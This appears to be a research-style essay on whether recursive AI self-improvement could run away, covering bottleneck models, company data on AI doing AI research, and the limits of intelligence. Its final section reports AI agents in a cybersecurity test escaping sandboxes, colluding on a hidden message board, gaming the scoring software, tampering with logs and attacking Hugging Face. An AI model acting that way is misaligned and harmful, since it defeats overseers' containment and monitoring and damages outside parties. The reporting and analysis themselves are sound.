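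Some measures could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. If an AI stopped making mistakes on a certain kind of task, the average time between its mistakes would be infinite, but its success rate would be 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still be poor at learning something new.

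### Do diminishing returns stop the loop?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that a claim of long, accelerating growth in intelligence needs unusually strong evidence, which its supporters haven't provided. One of his main reasons for doubt is that ideas become harder to find. His best example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

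Diminishing returns are real, but in this example they are far too weak to stop Solomonoff's loop. Chip density doubled roughly twenty times over that period, a millionfold increase. If the researchers had been AIs running on those chips, their number could also have grown about a millionfold, while the work needed only 18 times as many. The corresponding ratio of *λ* to *β* is almost 5. However, the calculation leaves out the factories and equipment, which have become much more expensive and which no number of AI researchers could replace.

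Thorstad also argues that performance grows more slowly than the resources behind it. For instance, computing power has grown exponentially, while chess programs have improved only linearly. But the shape of the chess curve depends on the scale, as it does with METR's horizon and Epoch's index. Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, as Ord explains, so a program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. Switching between a measure and its logarithm doesn't change whether growth ends in a singularity, though, because a quantity goes to infinity exactly when its logarithm does.

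Thorstad's point about scales still counts against anyone who treats exponential growth in computing power as exponential growth in intelligence.

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) writes that no system has improved itself in a sustained way in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that experiments designed to achieve this made modest gains for a cycle or two before stalling. He also argues that research is getting less productive. Annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on the MMLU test fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

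The MMLU figures are weak evidence, because gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum. The rest of the record is better evidence, but people did nearly all of the research in those sixty years. The theory predicts acceleration only once AI does most of the work, so its absence before then is little evidence against the theory. El Louadi also wrote before AI companies began to report, in 2026, that AI was doing a substantial part of their research.

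### Would a shortage of computing power stop it?

Thorstad also objects that progress can hit bottlenecks. For software, the most likely bottleneck is computing power, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting.

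Economists describe this with a formula that combines computing power for experiments, *E*, with researchers, *L*. If both count equally, research effort is:

(½*E*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

A negative *ρ* means that neither input is much use without the other. Set *E* to 1 and let the number of researchers grow without limit. The second term vanishes, and effort can't exceed 2^(−1/*ρ*) times its starting value. This ceiling depends heavily on *ρ*:

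| *ρ* | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a maximum speed-up in AI progress of about 30 times for *ρ* = −0.2, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. That limit would rule out a singularity, but a year's worth of progress would still take only about 12 days at first.

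In a 2025 paper, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies to try to measure how well researchers can replace computing power. They got opposite answers from two models. In the basic model, researchers and computing power replace each other easily, so computing power isn't much of a bottleneck. In the second, experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs to be useful, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

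Even a mild bottleneck could prevent a runaway. Ho and Whitfill consider the case *ρ* = 0, in which more researchers always help but computing power accounts for about two thirds of research effort. This cuts the effective *λ* to a third of its value, which moves all of their estimates of *λ*/*β* below 1. With Chan and colleagues' averages, *r* falls from 1.39 to about 0.46. The same data can therefore support a forecast of a tenfold speed-up in 18 months or of steadily slowing growth, depending on what one assumes about computing power.

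Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. This assumes that experiments can stay the same size. If they have to be a fixed fraction of the largest training run, the number of experiments doesn't grow, because more efficient software also makes the largest run effectively bigger.

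Much of the dispute is therefore about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. Chan and colleagues, however, point out that researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and that AI researchers might get better at this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, which would be much better evidence than either side has now.

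### The S-curve argument

People who think runaway growth is possible mostly accept the common objection that every exponential in nature turns into an S-curve. According to Ord, they claim only that growth might follow a hyperbola for a while before something stops it.

The effect of a ceiling depends on how high it is. In the example with *r* = 1.2, a ceiling at ten times the starting capability would end the acceleration in the fourth year, when it had barely begun, while a ceiling at a million times would not end it until the tenth. Physics, the design of neural networks or missing training data could each impose a ceiling, but we can't tell which would do so first just from knowing that growth levels off. The S-curve argument is therefore a good reason to reject growth to infinity, but it gives little reason to expect AI to stop near human level.

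### Which premises have evidence behind them?

Cunningham and colleagues list the quantities that decide whether the loop sustains itself, together with the data on each. Adding the assumptions that the models share gives this picture:

| Premise or quantity | Status | What researchers know |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in staff at leading AI companies | measured | two- to threefold a year |
| Growth in computing power for training | measured until 2024 | four- to fivefold a year |
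| Growth in the efficiency of AI software | estimated | mostly 2.5-fold to tenfold a year |
| *λ* and *β* | estimated | a ratio anywhere from 0.4 to 3.2 |
| How well researchers replace experiments | estimated | two opposite results |
| Computing power spent on running AI researchers | unknown | no published totals |
| Software twice as efficient does twice the research | assumed | true for the number of AIs, unclear for their quality |
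| Generation time can keep falling | assumed | some training runs now take three months or more |

Chalmers's proportionality thesis is an assumption. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* likewise assumes that research labour grows in proportion to the level of software, and holds computing power constant.

The estimate of efficiency growth can by itself determine whether the loop appears to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year and that research effort has also been tripling. Each tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch's index. To keep the loop going without more people or chips, those seven points have to make research roughly three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. Using a survey of Anthropic's staff that they think overstates the gain, they estimate it at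 about 9% per point since early 2025. That is below 15%, so by their calculation the loop doesn't sustain itself yet. But if efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest of the published estimates they cite, the same formula requires only about 7% per point, and the loop may already sustain itself.

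## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much AI helps the people who build it. AI companies published many figures about this in 2026. They measure four different things, and public statements often mix them up:

- the share of code that AI writes
- the share of research tasks that AI leads
- how much faster AI makes a single task
- how much faster AI progress as a whole becomes

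A runaway would have to show up in overall progress, which is the hardest of these to measure.

### Why large gains on tasks can mean small gains overall

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. The researchers spend one week writing code, five weeks waiting for experiments to run, and four weeks deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI writes all the code instantly, the project still takes nine weeks, which makes the research about 11% faster.

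More generally, if AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the time that AI can shorten | That part 4 times as fast | 50 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 14 | 20 |

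If AI can't speed up the work that takes half of a project's time, the project can at most double in speed, however good AI gets at the rest. At Anthropic, human review has already become the constraint as Claude writes more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The law treats the slow part as fixed, but it may not be. For example, Claude now reviews Anthropic's code too. An AI that chose experiments well would need fewer of them, which would cut the waiting time.

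### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's own count in *When AI builds itself*. Google says AI writes 75% of its new code and engineers approve all of it, according to Tom's Hardware.

The typical Anthropic engineer also added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the code is for jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have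 spent that long on them.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research as well as code. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 ("leads"), it does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

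Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Any bias toward high ratings would probably have affected the February results too, so the steep rise is more believable than the exact level. But even accurate ratings wouldn't measure speed, because Claude can lead a task that still takes as long as it did before. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff said they used Claude in 60% of their work but were only 50% more productive.

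On 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, whose estimates of real research horizons were far below METR's, interpreted the results on OpenAI's own research tasks as flat.

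OpenAI's researchers use these agents much more than they used to. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's spending on agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. OpenAI presumably wouldn't pay for this if it thought the agents were useless, but the chart doesn't show how much research they produce.

### How much faster AI makes a single task

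Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

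This result is impressive, but the 52 measures how much faster the code runs, not how much faster anyone does research. The starting code also left a lot of room for improvement, since a person could make it four times as fast within a working day. Code that experts have already tuned leaves much less room. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, even a superintelligence can only double the program's speed.

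METR ran a similar test on code that people had already improved many times. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models the record from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve on it. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it speeds up the harvest at first, but people still have to pick the rest.

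Companies also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

Answers like these are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on an earlier staff survey, and objected to the survey's small sample and how the company had framed the questions. METR's own research had also shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

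### Can AI choose what to research?

The training-code test specifies exactly what to improve and how to measure it. But in a lot of research, someone has to choose the question, decide what would answer it, and notice when an approach isn't working.

Anthropic has tried giving Claude more of this work. In an experiment published in April, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

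In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without an automatic score. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data differs from what a model expects. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus separate chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

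They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, which surprised colleagues of the research team who had expected the agents to get stuck in endless errors. But the agents' research judgment was poor. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again.

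The study was small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, which might have made them less open to a different approach. But the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted either paper, and a second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Newer models might do better, though they still showed poor judgment in METR's November tests.

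Anthropic got more hopeful results from another test, which used 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path. The company asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so this doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is stronger evidence of progress, though the judge was still Claude.

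How much this weakness matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that big new ideas, such as the transformer, arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude is already good at. If so, AI could speed up progress a lot without writing a good conference paper. Kirgis and colleagues concede they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing what share of its gains came from each kind of work.

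### Is progress as a whole faster?

A rough calculation shows how a large gain in researchers' productivity can produce a smaller gain in overall progress. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, and computing is most of the rest. If each input counts in proportion to its cost, total research effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

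Better software is also only part of progress, because companies train on more chips every year. If software efficiency normally triples in a year and the computing power used for training grows 4.5-fold, software accounts for about 42% of the total, measured in doublings. If software then improves 1.6 times as fast while computing power grows at the same rate as before, overall progress becomes about 25% faster. To double the pace of overall progress through software alone, researchers would have to be almost 40 times as productive.

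The calculation could easily be wrong by a large factor. It assumes, for example, that researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips any better than their share of the budget suggests. But it shows that researchers can become four times as productive while progress speeds up only slightly. Todd similarly concludes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

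The direct measurements are mixed. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model. In October, METR found that the pace at the company had doubled, which is much more than the calculation predicts. Either AI is helping more than predicted, or something else contributed, such as extra chips or catching up with rivals.

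Across the industry, the 2024 speed-up on Epoch's index began ten months before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, so AI agents can't have caused it. The pace has been fairly steady since, even though AI's share of the work has grown enormously. This is evidence against AI having had a large effect so far. But research may have been getting harder, and progress may have slowed without AI's help.

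Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the recent gain came from AI's own contribution and how much from chips, data and people. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's June report doesn't give this breakdown. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in January that the available evidence, almost all of it released voluntarily by companies, was too poor to forecast where automated research is heading.

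In the paper by Chan, Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others, the tenfold speed-up starts only once AI can do all of the research. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude does none of the company's research without people.

### Does this count as self-improvement?

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. In a note published by METR (2026) in July, two researchers who worked on Cunningham and colleagues' paper found that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or an AI that builds its successor without people. Recursive self-improvement began years ago under the loosest definition but hasn't begun under the strictest. Marcus called Anthropic's June report a "bait and switch" because it discussed self-improvement but mostly showed people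 writing code faster with AI.

Riemer and Peter, the Sydney researchers, make the more basic objection that a model can't improve itself, however much code it writes, because its weights stay fixed once people start using it. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts.

They are right about a single model, but each model can help build its successor, so no model has to change itself. Cunningham and colleagues define the strength of this feedback loop as how much an increase in one generation's ability raises the ability of the next. Computers have improved this way for decades, with engineers using each generation of chips to design better ones.

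Fixed weights limit how fast the loop can run, because each round needs new training. They may also make long projects harder, because an agent that spends six days on a problem doesn't learn from the experience as a human researcher would. It has to rely on its notes and the limited text it can see at once. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI research could remove this limit by finding algorithms that let a model keep learning while people use it.

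## What would stay impossible for any intelligence?

Even a machine that improved itself for centuries could not do some things, because logic or physics rules them out for everyone. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that treats superintelligence as a serious prospect, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn that AI far beyond human level would not be omnipotent, and that feats such as curing ageing or reshaping matter at will with nanobots would not be guaranteed. The firmest limits concern computation, prediction, physics and missing information.

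### Computation

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H answers "stops", D runs forever, and if H answers "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is therefore always wrong, so H can't exist. An AI is also a program, so this limit applies to it however intelligent it is.

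The theorem rules out a method that works every time, but an AI could still be right about nearly every program that anyone cares about. For example, a program could check the error bound implied by the Riemann Hypothesis for one number after another and stop at the first failure. Nobody knew whether this program would ever stop until November, when Alpöge and Claude's proof showed that it won't.

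Other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. Suppose a planner has to make a series of yes-or-no choices, and the only way to find the best combination is to try every one. Each extra choice doubles the number of combinations. A computer that tries a trillion combinations a second can handle 64 choices in a year. A computer a million times as fast can handle 84, because doubling a number 20 times multiplies it by about a million.

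The weak point in this example is "the only way". For many problems, people believe that no method is much faster than trying everything, but they haven't proved it. A standard test case is 3-SAT, where the task is to decide whether a list of conditions, each involving at most three yes-or-no variables, can all be satisfied at once. In 1999 two computer scientists conjectured that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

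On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI had checked its proof in Lean. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the two computer scientists were helping to organize an independent review. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) already treats the hypothesis as false. It points out that an older, slightly weaker hypothesis is still plausible, and that many results built on the stronger one survive with small changes.

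The new methods are useless in practice. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a preprint he wrote with Claude, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how big a problem has to be before Anthropic's method beats the best existing ones. Even in a relatively easy case, and after his own improvements, the problem would need about 2^420 conditions, while the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. So AI seems to have overturned a widely held belief about a limit without changing what any computer can solve. A much better method could still turn up because nobody has proved that 3-SAT is hard, but nobody will find a way around Turing's theorem, which has been proved.

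### Prediction

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast starts at *e*₀ and doubles every *d* days, it reaches a size *E* that makes the forecast useless after

*T* = *d* · log₂(*E*/*e*₀)

days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely divides *e*₀ by 1,000. This adds about 10*d* days to the forecast, however long it was before.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) cites an estimate that making the starting error ten times smaller would extend useful weather forecasts outside the tropics from about 10 days to about 15. If every further tenfold improvement also added five days, measurements a thousand times better would extend forecasts to only 25 days. Even that is probably too optimistic, because very small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. The usual estimate of the limit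 is about two weeks, which *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018) traces to computer experiments in the 1960s.

The 2025 study casts some doubt on this limit. The researchers used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions for "forecasts" of past weather, which were then accurate at least 33 days ahead. But they chose the adjustments using what the weather later did, so the study suggests that good enough starting conditions exist but not that anyone could find them in time.

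Better instruments can't eliminate the error either. Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. An error the size of an atom grows as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Starting with an error a thousand times smaller would add only about four bounces. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that no intelligence could remove all of this error, because some of it comes from quantum uncertainty.

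Forecasters can still estimate probabilities. They now run many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and count how often each outcome occurs. A superintelligence might do this perfectly and still not know whether it will rain in London on a particular day next month.

### Physics

The speed of light limits how fast a large machine can compute, as well as how far it can reach. A signal needs at least 42 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, and a modern chip goes through more than 100 million cycles in that time. Such a computer could do an enormous amount of work in parallel, but any calculation that needs results from both sides has to wait for them to arrive.

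Computing also takes energy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least *k*·*T*·ln 2 joules, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

That amount of energy is tiny, but it adds up quickly in a search that doubles in size with every added choice. If a computer ran at exactly this minimum, erased only one bit for each combination it tried, and used the entire output of the Sun, it could try every combination of 181 yes-or-no choices in a year. With 200 choices, it would need almost 400,000 years. A colder computer needs less energy per bit, but cooling it to a hundredth of room temperature would add fewer than seven choices to what it could search in a year. In principle, a computer that erases almost nothing could avoid the minimum, but it would still have to go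 through the combinations.

Today's AI chips are far from this limit. Each arithmetic operation uses more than 100 million times the minimum energy for one bit, though an operation involves many bits. The energy supply limits computing much sooner. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives a ceiling on computing from the power a facility can draw, after losses in conversion and cooling. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that power, cooling and construction time may hold AI back well before any fundamental limit does.

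### Missing information

Sometimes the available data don't determine the answer. Suppose two theories, A and B, both explain everything anyone has observed. Bayes' rule says how much an observation should change the odds between them:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true)/(probability of the data if B is true)

If both theories give the data the same probability, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A better reasoner may have started with better odds, perhaps because it noticed that one theory is simpler, but it needs new data to improve them further.

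Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has a background in physics and biology, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but not to zero, and collecting new data takes time. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack over five years from 10% to 9%. By the usual statistical standards, a five-year trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If an AI designed a better drug that cut the risk to 5%, the trial would need only about 430 patients per group. The AI might also find an early sign in the blood that predicts heart attacks, so that the trial could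 end sooner, but someone would first have to check that the sign does predict them.

### Which limits can intelligence get around?

Amodei's essay asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. His comparison is an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He lists five things that can play the part of the planes:

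- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- the need for data
- intrinsic complexity, including chaos
- constraints from humans, such as laws and people's habits
- physical laws

He concludes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", and rejects both the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He expects these factors to hold intelligence back at first. Later, he expects it to find ways around most of them, for instance by replacing slow animal experiments with tests on cells, with only the physical laws remaining as absolute limits.

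The fourth item is different from the rest because laws and habits limit an AI that respects them. An AI that didn't care about breaking the law or harming people would be limited by them only to the extent that people could enforce them. Amodei says he is describing an AI that shares human values, so his list is a better guide to how quickly a well-behaved AI could cure diseases than to what a hostile one could do.

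Some readers think even the other items are too restrictive. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of Amodei's bottlenecks. That is a fair question about growing cells, where scientists have found shortcuts before, but a much weaker objection to the speed of light as a limit.

Ord, whose model of self-improvement makes growth to infinity look very unlikely, lists the ceilings at which an intelligence explosion could stop instead:

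| Ceiling | Why growth could stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | even a perfect reasoner has to experiment, and can't predict everything |
| Resources | the solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy |
| Type of hardware | the best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
| Type of algorithm | the best possible neural network may waste most of its computing power |
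| Training data | some skills may leave too little record to learn from |
| The starting AI | its own flaws may stop the process early |

The first two ceilings are extremely high, but nobody knows how high the others are. An intelligence explosion that stopped for lack of training data could leave an AI that was brilliant at mathematics but mediocre at negotiation, and the AI might need a new kind of algorithm to improve further.

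### What the limits don't rule out

All the absolute limits apply to people too, and we are nowhere near most of them. Light, for example, travels about three million times as fast as the fastest signals in human nerves. We can't solve the halting problem or forecast next month's weather, yet we decide whether gorillas survive. An AI as far ahead of us as we are of gorillas could be just as unable to do either.

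Approximate answers are also often good enough. A salesman who has to visit 60 cities can choose from nearly as many routes as there are atoms in the observable universe. No computer could try them all, but ordinary software usually finds a route within a few per cent of the shortest in less than a second. An AI planning a company's deliveries or a cyberattack would rarely need the perfect plan.

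Chaotic systems are easier to manage than to predict. Heninger argues that chaos limits how skilled a pinball player can be. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objects that Heninger's calculation leaves out the player. The objection seems logically right to me, since a player with good reflexes can catch the ball on a flipper and start again from a known position.

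 The same is true of plans. An airline can't forecast the weather a month ahead, so it carries spare fuel.

The limits therefore refute the fifth claim, that AI's power is unlimited, but have little bearing on the claims about superintelligence, self-improvement or control. An AI could be better than every expert and still be unable to predict a pinball machine, and it could improve itself a thousandfold and still have finite power. The item on Ord's list most relevant to control may be that even a perfect reasoner can lose an unbalanced game. A perfect chess player with only a king loses to a competent amateur with a king and a queen. So whether an AI could overpower people depends on what each side starts with as well as on how clever the AI is.

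An AI could be dangerous without being all-powerful, but writers who think the danger is overstated sometimes treat limits on an AI's power as evidence that it is safe. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that fears of an all-powerful superintelligence appear exaggerated, partly because extra computing power helps most with well-structured problems such as chess and coding, and partly because no AI could gather the data it needs on its own. Both are reasons to doubt omnipotence. But an AI that persuaded or paid people to collect data wouldn't have to gather it alone, and extra computing power could help it break into computers, since that is largely a coding problem.

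A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* says AI Impacts makes a similar jump. The article questions whether there is "ample headroom" above human ability, but its argument shows only that the headroom is finite. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an AI could do and still concludes that it could outsmart humanity and take over. Likewise, the AI that worries Amodei in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the risks of AI, is the same one he described in 2024, with all five limits in place.

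An AI could be far more intelligent than people and still have limits. Ord notes that discussions of self-improvement sometimes tacitly assume that an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. Readers could make the same mistake about Wang's machine, which is "1000x smarter" than people in every field. Even with measurements a thousand times better, its weather forecasts would reach only about two weeks further ahead.

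## How much can AI do in the world outside a test?

Knowing how to do something is often the smaller part of getting it done. An AI that had worked out how to empty a bank or cure a disease would still need most of the following:

- access to the right systems, such as the bank's network
- physical means, such as machines or people willing to do the work
- money
- permission from owners, employers or the law
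- time to try something, see the result and try again
- a way past anyone who objects

Tests of AI usually provide most of these. The model gets tools and computing power, it can fail without consequences, and nobody tries to stop it. Outside tests, AI has come closest to control in computer systems, where it can act by writing a line of text and get the result in seconds. It has the least control over machines that move around in the physical world.

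### Computer networks

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

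A newer version of Mythos Preview soon did better, finishing The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It also finished a second simulation, built around the kind of computers that run industrial equipment, in three out of ten. Small gains in reliability make a big difference over this many steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard, going from three successes in ten to six would mean getting each step right 98.4% of the time instead of 96.3%.

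However, the institute had told the models to attack and had given them access to the network. No defender was watching, and the models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. Stronger models have come out since.

A rough calculation shows how much a defender could matter. Suppose a model would succeed 60% of the time on an undefended network. If a defender has a 5% chance of catching it at each of the 32 steps, its chance of success falls to about 12%. An attacker targeting one particular bank would therefore probably fail, but one that tries 20 such networks has a better than 90% chance of getting into at least one.

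### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was running the agents through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment that was supposed to keep it away from the other agents and from outside systems, but some got out and attacked the company.

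Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating agents' behavior, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on the entire test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

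About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR concluded that the main purpose was to learn how the scoring software worked. So the agents broke in to get a better test score, and the investigators' published findings don't describe any attempt to gain money or lasting power.

Some experts blame the safeguards. Crowcroft, the Cambridge computer scientist, told Live Science that engineers build secure sandboxes all the time. He has helped design one for confidential data in Britain's National Health Service. He described the agents' methods as the automated equivalent of an amateur hacker's and said that they had not reached any confidential data. Marcus calls the incident a drill, because a person at OpenAI launched the agents and the company had left its ordinary safety filters off. In his view, a system that needs this much help isn't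 uncontrollable.

The investigators saw it differently. One of them wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Researchers also told Axios that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

Both explanations are probably right. Weak barriers explain how the agents got out, but not what they did next. A model from 2023 in the same sandbox couldn't have coordinated hundreds of copies of itself for days. Marcus is right that OpenAI gave the agents a head start, but companies will keep giving agents computing power, tools and hard tasks because these make them useful.

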